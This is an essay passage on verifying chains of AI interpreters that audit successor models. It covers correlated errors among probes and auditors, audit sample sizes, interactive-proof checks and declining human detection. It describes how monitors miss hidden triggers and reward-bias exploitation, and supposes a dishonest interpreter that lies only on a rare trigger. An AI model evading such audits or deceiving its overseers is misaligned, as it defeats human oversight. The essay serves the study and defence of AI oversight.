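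Using probes to read models' activations reduced shared errors, but almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. The researchers compared pairs of probes with pairs of the models' own yes-or-no answers, adjusted so that both methods accepted equally many claims. Joint acceptance of false claims was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes, but the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers. The comparison did not test pairing a probe with an answer, so a probe that checks a model's answers might still make different mistakes.

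Different training data might help too, but the evidence is thin. Gorbett and colleagues fitted the two probes in a pair on separate halves of the data, which slightly lowered the correlation for one type of probe but left joint errors unchanged. Most of the overlap presumably came from the underlying models, and no one has an easy way to train two large models on truly separate data.

Changing the method looks more promising. In AuditBench, the summaries that slightly lowered the investigator's overall success rate came from Petri, an auditing system that holds long conversations with the target. Sheshadri and colleagues found that these summaries still helped with some behaviours. With them, the investigator identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. It did worse on a behaviour related to animal welfare, succeeding in 37 runs with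 the summaries and 60 with chat alone. Petri's long conversations seem to bring out behaviour that a single question often misses, but its standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage in high-stakes situations and leave much else untested.

If repeated runs on the same behaviour are independent, two chat investigations would both miss these two behaviours 27% of the time on average, compared with 14.5% for one chat and one Petri investigation. Two Petri investigations would do nearly as well as the mixed pair, at 15.4%, so part of the gain comes from choosing the better method for the harder behaviour. These are also only two of the 14 behaviours, and they show an unusually sharp contrast.

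The investigator that had Petri's summaries and could also chat found the animal-welfare behaviour less often than the one that could only chat. Complementary methods therefore seem to work better when separate investigators use them and people compare the verdicts afterwards. But no additional tool helped much on the hardest group of AuditBench models, which suggests that different methods can still share a blind spot.

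### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Later targets in a chain have no known answers, so we can't use them to measure how often two interpreters are wrong together. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial solution. They gave each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Two models that each accept both claims must therefore share an error, even if nobody has checked which claim is true.

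On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The test could prove only that at least 2% to 11% were false, depending on the dataset. It missed the rest mainly because a model can be wrong without contradicting itself, by accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. A developer could try the same test on two interpreters by asking each whether a target behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, and separately whether it behaves the same. Shared contradictions would be a reason not to trust the interpreters' agreement, but finding none would reveal little about mistakes that are consistent.

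### An interpreter that starts as a copy of its target

In a natural language autoencoder, the reconstructor tests what the verbalizer writes, but both start as copies of the target model, so they are very similar. If the target can't describe something it computes, the verbalizer may not be able to either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility with the example of a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations.

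An omission like this should make the reconstruction slightly worse. But even the finished systems leave 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained, so one missing mechanism may go unnoticed.

Starting the interpreter as a copy of the target also has an advantage, because the interpreter inherits the target's knowledge. Anthropic tested this on a model trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. The model had learned about these biases from documents describing an invented research paper, none of which were in the autoencoder's training data. The autoencoder's explanations still described the model's odd behaviour as exploiting known biases, and sometimes named the invented study. Auditing agents with the autoencoder could find the root cause of the behaviour without access to the model's training data. An interpreter with a different origin might not have recognised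 the reference. The result depended on the layer, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not where they came from.

The shared origin matters less when researchers can check a finding against other evidence. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. These examples came from the training data rather than from activations, so a blind spot in the autoencoder could not have produced them.

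### A second checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying two probabilities is justified even though the checkers are not known to fail independently. Checker A is complicated and will sometimes fail, while checker B is so simple that it may have no faults. They had in mind systems such as the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where the main shutdown system has about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor.

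Suppose a chain has an interpreter, A, that passes a flawed model 5% of the time, and a simple checker, B, that can also reject the model. B has a 10% chance of being imperfect.

1. If B is perfect, it catches every flawed model, so the link does not fail even when A does.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A fails.
3. The link can then fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
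4. B's imperfection is a fact about B as a whole. Learning that B has a fault somewhere does not make A any more likely to fail on the model at hand.

The chance of failure is therefore at most 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Step 4 does not work for an ordinary second checker that misses 10% of flaws, because it may miss the same hard cases that A misses.

The benefit can be even greater over a whole chain. If the same B serves at all ten links, the chain can fail only if B is imperfect. In that case it fails 40% of the time, as it would with A alone, so the total risk is 4%. However long the chain, the risk never exceeds the 10% chance that B is imperfect. If a developer needs a new B at every link, this cap no longer applies, because each new checker might be imperfect. The risk is then about 5% over ten links and keeps growing as links are added.

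This works only if B is perfect, meaning that it never passes a flawed model of any kind it will be used to check. Even a very low miss rate is not enough. B may still reject sound models, but developers have to deal with the consequences, and Littlewood and Rushby treat such false alarms as a separate risk. The estimates for A and B must also be independent. If learning that A was worse than expected would also lower people's confidence in B, they cannot simply multiply their best estimates.

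The most serious limit is a mistake that affects both checkers from the start, such as a wrong idea of what counts as a flaw. If *C* is the probability of such a mistake, the bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × 5% × 10%

With *C* at 1%, the link's error rate can be as high as 1.5%, the same figure as the floor in the common-cause example. UK nuclear assessors follow a recommended limit for such common causes and do not accept estimates below one in 100,000. There is good reason to assume a far higher *C* for an interpreter that looks for deception or hidden goals, because neither has an agreed definition.

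A checker can also do harm while working exactly as specified. When an Airbus A300 stalled in 1997, a monitoring system classified the plane's violent rolling as faulty data because its designers had considered such roll rates implausible. The system reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

### Could proofs play this part?

A natural candidate for B is a program that checks mathematical proofs. It would pass a model only if someone supplied a valid proof that the model had the required property. The program that finds the proof can be large and untrustworthy, because only the checker has to be right. Littlewood and Rushby mention a proof checker whose core is about 400 lines long and has been proved sound. They argue that careful work can reduce the doubt about a formally verified component to about one in 1,000. They consider errors in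 the specification a greater danger than errors in the proof checker.

This would be especially valuable in a chain. A flawed B could write the proof about C without passing on its flaw, because an invalid proof would fail the check. The same small program could check the proofs at every generation, as the cap on the total risk requires.

The closest existing work is on compact proofs, which Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2024. They trained very small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, worked out how the networks did it, and used this to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Running the network on every possible input always works as a proof, but the number of inputs soon becomes unmanageable. An account of the mechanism allows a much shorter proof, and a more faithful account gives a tighter bound. Later work applied similar methods to small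 networks that do modular addition and other group operations.

A compact proof therefore tests an explanation without depending on whether a reader finds it plausible. If an interpreter gives a false account of the mechanism, the proof based on it should fail or give a poor bound. But these networks are tiny, and the researchers identified a problem that gets worse with size. For any part of a network where they can't describe any structure, the proof must use the worst case, and these worst cases add up until the bound is almost uninformative. For a large language model, a checker that required such a proof would currently reject every candidate explanation.

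The other obstacle is stating the property to prove. A bound on average accuracy does not rule out a harmful behaviour that appears on one input in a million, and one such input might be enough for a flawed interpreter to do harm. A chain needs a proof that a model will report truthfully on its successor, and nobody knows how to state that requirement mathematically. Until someone does, a proof checker could at most take over narrow parts of a link where people can state exactly what they want, and the rest would still depend on checkers that may share blind spots.

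## Fresh human audits at each generation

Interpreters that share a blind spot will all pass the same flawed model, which then helps to check the next generation. People could break this pattern by examining every generation afresh. If they caught every flaw, no error would carry over to the next generation, and the length of the chain would hardly matter. How close they can get to catching every flaw depends on what they examine, how much they can examine, and how well they spot mistakes.

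### Three things called an audit

Suppose B has examined C and written a report. People who say they audited B's work may mean that they read the report and found it convincing. They may mean that they picked some of its claims at random and tested each one using raw evidence, such as C's activations or their own experiments. Or they may mean that they tested B on other models, with planted behaviours that they chose.

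Reading the report does not count as a human audit here, because everything the reader sees comes from B. If B left out a mechanism, the reader can't tell from the report. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for scientific research, includes a test of how much the raw evidence matters. The researchers took 50 claims from the system's work, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. The auditor scored 0.965 with the full research record and 0.268 with only the report, where 1 means finding every altered claim and flagging no others.

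People can check an automated grader by grading the same explanations themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a grader to decide whether explanations of activations mentioned a test. Two of them graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the grader reads explanations correctly, but no evidence that the explanations are true, since the people and the grader read the same text. Agreement can be lower when reviewers can search for more evidence. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), reviewers who could do so kept only 14 of 20 automated verdicts (70%) on whether evidence supported a research claim. The researchers had selected those 20 cases, so 70% is not a general accuracy rate.

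Testing claims from raw evidence is independent of B only if people draw the sample and run the experiments with tools that B did not write. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes checking AI-produced results with several separate tools, but acknowledges that the same AI writes the instructions for all of them and could make the same misreading in each. It suggests that a person or a different model repeat the audit on a sample. Even then, B has chosen which claims to make, so auditors also need to sample parts of C that the report never mentions to have any chance of finding omissions.

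With planted behaviours, B cannot influence the answer key. As with any test of this kind, though, B may do better on the test models than on C.

### How many clean checks are enough

If a share *p* of B's claims are false, the chance that *n* random checks all come out clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At an error rate of 1%, 300 checks would all be clean about 5% of the time. People who find no errors in 300 checks can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. The general rule is

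*p* < 3/*n*, approximately

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

To keep the total error across ten links to 5%, each link needs an error rate of at most 0.5%. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 600 checks per link that find no errors. But the chance that at least one of the ten bounds is wrong could then be as high as 40%. For 95% confidence that all ten hold, each needs 99.5% confidence, which takes about 1,060 such checks per link. If auditors notice only half of the errors they look at, they will see a true rate of 0.5% as 0.25%, and the required number of checks doubles in both cases.

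| Clean checks needed at each link | Auditors notice every error | Auditors notice half |
|---|---|---|
| Each bound holds with 95% confidence | 600 | 1,200 |
| All ten bounds hold together with 95% confidence | 1,060 | 2,120 |

At an hour per check, 1,060 checks at each of ten links would take one person about six years. A large developer could afford that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that experts review a random sample, for example 5%, of the explanations an automated system produces, without knowing which ones other checks have flagged. At 5%, B would have to produce 12,000 explanations to give the auditors 600.

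B's true error rate also has to be well below the bound for B to pass reliably. If it is 0.1%, 600 checks will turn up at least one error 45% of the time. Auditors can decide beforehand to tolerate one error, but then they need about 950 checks for the same bound.

A more basic difficulty in applying this to ε is that ε is a rate over models, so even 600 clean checks of the report on C don't show how often reports like it lead to a wrong verdict.

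Planted behaviours get closer, because each test model yields a whole verdict. If 10% of candidates are flawed and the interpreter wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, as assumed earlier, an ε of 0.5% corresponds to a miss rate of 4.3%. An interpreter that found all the planted behaviours in 69 tests would show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 4.3%. This is far fewer than 600 tests because most candidates are sound before anyone checks them. But the 69 behaviours have to be a random sample of the flaws that matter, and nobody knows how to draw one. Repeated runs on the same behaviour don't count as new tests. AuditBench has 14 behaviours, so finding all of them would show with the same confidence only that an interpreter's miss rate is below about 19%.

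### The one mechanism that matters

The main objection to sampling is that it bounds the rate of ordinary mistakes, while the safety of C may depend on a single unusual mechanism. Suppose B's report contains 10,000 claims and one of them is false and decisive. A random sample of 600 has a 6% chance of including it. The other 94% of the time, the audit may come out clean, and people will correctly conclude that fewer than 50 of the claims (0.5%) are false, but they won't have checked the decisive one. If B left the mechanism out of the report, no sample of the report's claims can include it.

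Omissions also seem harder to catch than false statements. In one comparison in *DiscoveryAgent*, someone removed a report's warning that the researchers had used the same data to both choose and evaluate a model. All three AI auditors missed the omission, although the evidence was there, scattered across separate experiments.

Auditors could concentrate on the claims that matter most. If only 200 of the 10,000 claims bear on the verdict, they can check all 200. This works if people can tell which claims those are. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers letting an AI agent pick out the key research for people to review, but points out that the reviewers would then be relying on the agent's judgement of what is important.

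Engineers met the same limit when they tried to show that software was safe enough to fly aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would expect to wait over a million years for one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

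Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't save enough time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a longer version of the paper, Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. To reach the target, the programmers would have needed to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Running several versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem, because showing that two of them almost never fail together takes as much testing as the whole system would.

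An ε of 0.5% is a far milder requirement, and Butler and Finelli's argument doesn't rule out testing for it. Their limit applies to the rare decisive case. If B reports honestly except when it meets a particular trigger, and the trigger appears in one input in a million, people need about three million clean checks of random inputs to rule it out. Looking inside B is supposed to avoid this problem, because the mechanism that responds to the trigger is present even when the trigger isn't, but people then need an interpreter that can find that mechanism.

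### How well people check

The claim that auditors notice half of the errors is an assumption. Experiments with human checkers suggest that the true share depends heavily on what checkers see first and what help they have.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) tested whether people can judge the answers of an AI model they know is right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first study, 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, talked to the model, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it.

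Half of the people had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference overall, but when the model was wrong, those who had read the arguments were more often right. Many of the people who corrected the model noticed that it had contradicted itself, which would not work on a model that is wrong in a consistent way or that deceives competently.

The second study gave 106 freelancers the model's answer and reasoning, and then about 20 minutes per question to research it online. The research made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Some of them received a $15 bonus for each right answer, but this did not prevent the effect. Research questions suggested by the model didn't help either. Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and were just as accurate on average, at 73%. Two of those ten scored higher than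 all 106 freelancers.

In a chain, auditors should reach their own conclusions before they read the interpreter's report. This takes little extra effort, and it lets researchers measure how often auditors change their minds for the worse after reading the report.

Barring people from all AI help would go too far. *DeepFact* (2026) had experts check claims in AI-written research reports. Working alone, they felt confident but were right only 60.8% of the time. They improved substantially after examining an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and better agents helped them more. *DiscoveryAgent* reports an even larger difference from a test that gave reviewers an hour to find errors deliberately inserted into a paper about an AI system's work. Reviewers with the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each, while those who could also question an AI auditor with access to the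 system's research records found 3.5. Each group had only four people, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

This is a problem for fresh human audits. People with the raw evidence but no AI help may find almost nothing in the time available. With AI help they find much more, but the audit is only as independent as the helper. A helper other than B, from a different family of models, would at least not be checking its own report, though it could still miss the same things as B.

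*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that if AI agents learn from human approval, their remaining mistakes will be mostly the kind that people overlook. If developers trained B until the audits came out clean, the doubled sample of 1,200 checks would be useless, because it was doubled on the assumption that auditors had an even chance of noticing each error. Audit results, like an interpreter's verdicts, should therefore stay out of training.

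### Checks that a dishonest interpreter cannot talk its way past

The sampling rule assumes that the auditor makes no mistakes or errs at a known rate, and that the interpreter can't influence the checks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces these assumptions with explicit bounds. Its example is a conference organiser who has to decide whether an AI-written schedule is free of conflicts.

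1. Before talking to the AI, the organiser writes down every requirement that the schedule has to meet, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once.
2. In each round, the organiser draws a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.
3. If a check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule.
4. Each passed check increases an evidence score, which starts at 1. The organiser accepts the schedule when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of approving a false claim. For a risk of 5%, the score has to reach 20.

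The size of the increase depends on two numbers. One is *q*, the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim. The other is *c*, the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. Together they limit the chance that a false claim passes a round to

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

and each pass multiplies the score by 1/*q̄*. If the claim is false, the score is multiplied by 1/*q̄* with probability at most *q̄* and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it cannot grow. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that the risk of accepting a false claim is therefore at most δ, whatever strategy the AI uses and however it adapts to earlier questions. The rounds don't have to be independent.

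Applying this theorem requires values for its bounds. With 100 requirements, a schedule with one conflict fails a random check 1% of the time, so *q* is 99%. If the organiser performs at least 90% of checks correctly, keeping the risk to 5% requires 332 passed checks. The ordinary sampling rule gives the same number for an error rate of 1% and an auditor who notices 90% of errors. Unlike that rule, the protocol keeps its guarantee even if the AI is dishonest, and it lets the organiser stop as soon as the score is high enough. It does not make rare errors easier to find, and with only 100 requirements, checking them all would be quicker.

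Long reviews also put true claims at risk of rejection. The protocol guarantees acceptance of a true claim only if every check is correct, and at 90% accuracy per check, the chance that all 332 are correct is practically zero.

The method is much more powerful when a single error shows up in many checks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a claim that multiplying two large tables of numbers, **A** and **B**, gives a third, **C**. The reviewer picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies both **AB** and **C** by it, and compares the results. If even one entry in **C** is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. With the human reliability they assume, five checks reduce the risk of accepting a wrong answer to 3.3%, while a right answer has at least a 91% chance of being accepted.

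The claim that C has no mechanism that would make it an untrustworthy interpreter is much more like the schedule, except that nobody has the complete list of requirements. Without that list, *q* is unknown and the theorem can't be applied. Making one hidden mechanism disturb half of all possible checks, as the random list does for a wrong entry, would solve most of the problem of rare errors, but nobody has done this for a language model. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested their protocol on people, so the values of *c* in their examples are assumptions.

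### An audit every third link

People may lack the resources for a full audit at every generation. Suppose ε is 2% at every link, an audit catches 80% of flawed models, and developers replace each model it catches with a sound one. Assume also that flaws never disappear without an audit.

Out of 1,000 chains, about 59 have a flawed model after three links. An audit catches 47 of these and leaves 12. Three more links bring the number of flawed chains up to 70, and the next audit cuts it to 14. From then on, the number rises to about 72 before each audit and falls to 14 after it, however long the chains are. Without audits, it would approach 1,000 as the chains got longer.

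The timing of the last audit matters a good deal. When people audit a ten-link chain after links 3, 6 and 9, the last link goes unaudited, and 3.4% of chains end with a flawed model. Auditing after links 4, 7 and 10 instead lowers this to 1.5% for the same amount of work.

Now suppose the targets become harder for people to understand, so the detection rate falls by a tenth at each generation. It is 80% after the first link, 72% after the second, and 31% after the tenth.

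| Audits in a chain of ten links | Final model flawed, detection stays at 80% | Final model flawed, detection falls by a tenth each generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| After links 3, 6 and 9 | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| After links 4, 7 and 10 | 1.5% | 7.4% |
| After every link | 0.5% | 3.4% |

Audits are well worth having over ten links even if their detection rate declines, but they help much less over longer chains. After 30 links with an audit at every third, 28% of chains have a flawed model, compared with 1.4% if detection had stayed at 80% and 45% without any audits. The total error stays bounded only if people's ability to detect flaws keeps pace with the models.

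The table is optimistic in one respect, because it treats every audit as a new chance to catch a flaw that people missed before. If people instead always recognise four in five flaws and never the rest, 3.9% of ten-link chains with an audit at every link end with a flawed model, rather than 0.5%. After 100 links, the share is 33%.

### Why detection might fall

Good interpreters may also make people worse at checking. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice while an automated checker does most of the checking. A better checker makes human skill less useful from day to day, so the organisation maintains less of it. In the simulation, an organisation with a weak checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first breaks down. With a strong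 checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%.

Those results come from a model, and the nearest evidence from practice comes from colonoscopy. After hospitals introduced AI that points out suspicious growths, doctors working without it found growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. Gan and Gan caution that the study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain part of the drop.

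Retraining people once a problem appears may come too late. If auditors lose a tenth of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, they need 37% more skill than the minimum when the problem appears. To keep reactor operators in practice, nuclear regulators in the United States require them to work at least seven eight-hour shifts per quarter or go through supervised shifts before resuming the job. Developers could set a similar minimum for audits without AI help, and plant known errors in the material to measure how many the auditors catch.

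Auditors can also compensate by becoming more suspicious. In Gan and Gan's simulation, when the strong checker is unavailable, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection from 21.5% to 50.6%. This suits a chain well because wrongful rejections hardly affect ε. But developers under pressure to release a model will be tempted to overrule an auditor who rejects one sound model in five.

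### What people can check in a model that exceeds them

People can test a prediction about a mechanism without understanding the mechanism. For example, they can ablate part of C and see whether its behaviour changes as B predicted. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes turning explanations into testable claims that an independent party can recompute. People can also compare a quotation with its source, confirm that an experiment was run, and score B on behaviours they planted. These checks don't get much harder as C becomes more capable, as long as B behaves the same way whether or not it is being checked.

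People find it harder to judge what a set of correct results shows as a whole. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that safety arguments about very capable systems may use concepts that people can't follow, or rest on evidence with hidden connections that people can't trace. Splitting an argument into small steps only partly helps. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

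When questions are too hard for a checker, it may also stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones without any outward sign. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations, separate from their protocol, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers and decided whether to accept them. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones unchanged. On the much harder questions of a test called Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Haiku still asked questions and gave verdicts, so the failure could be detected only by comparing its verdicts with the answer key. To notice a similar decline, human auditors of a late generation would need to test themselves on planted behaviours of similar difficulty, and it is not clear that people could still design such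 tests by then.
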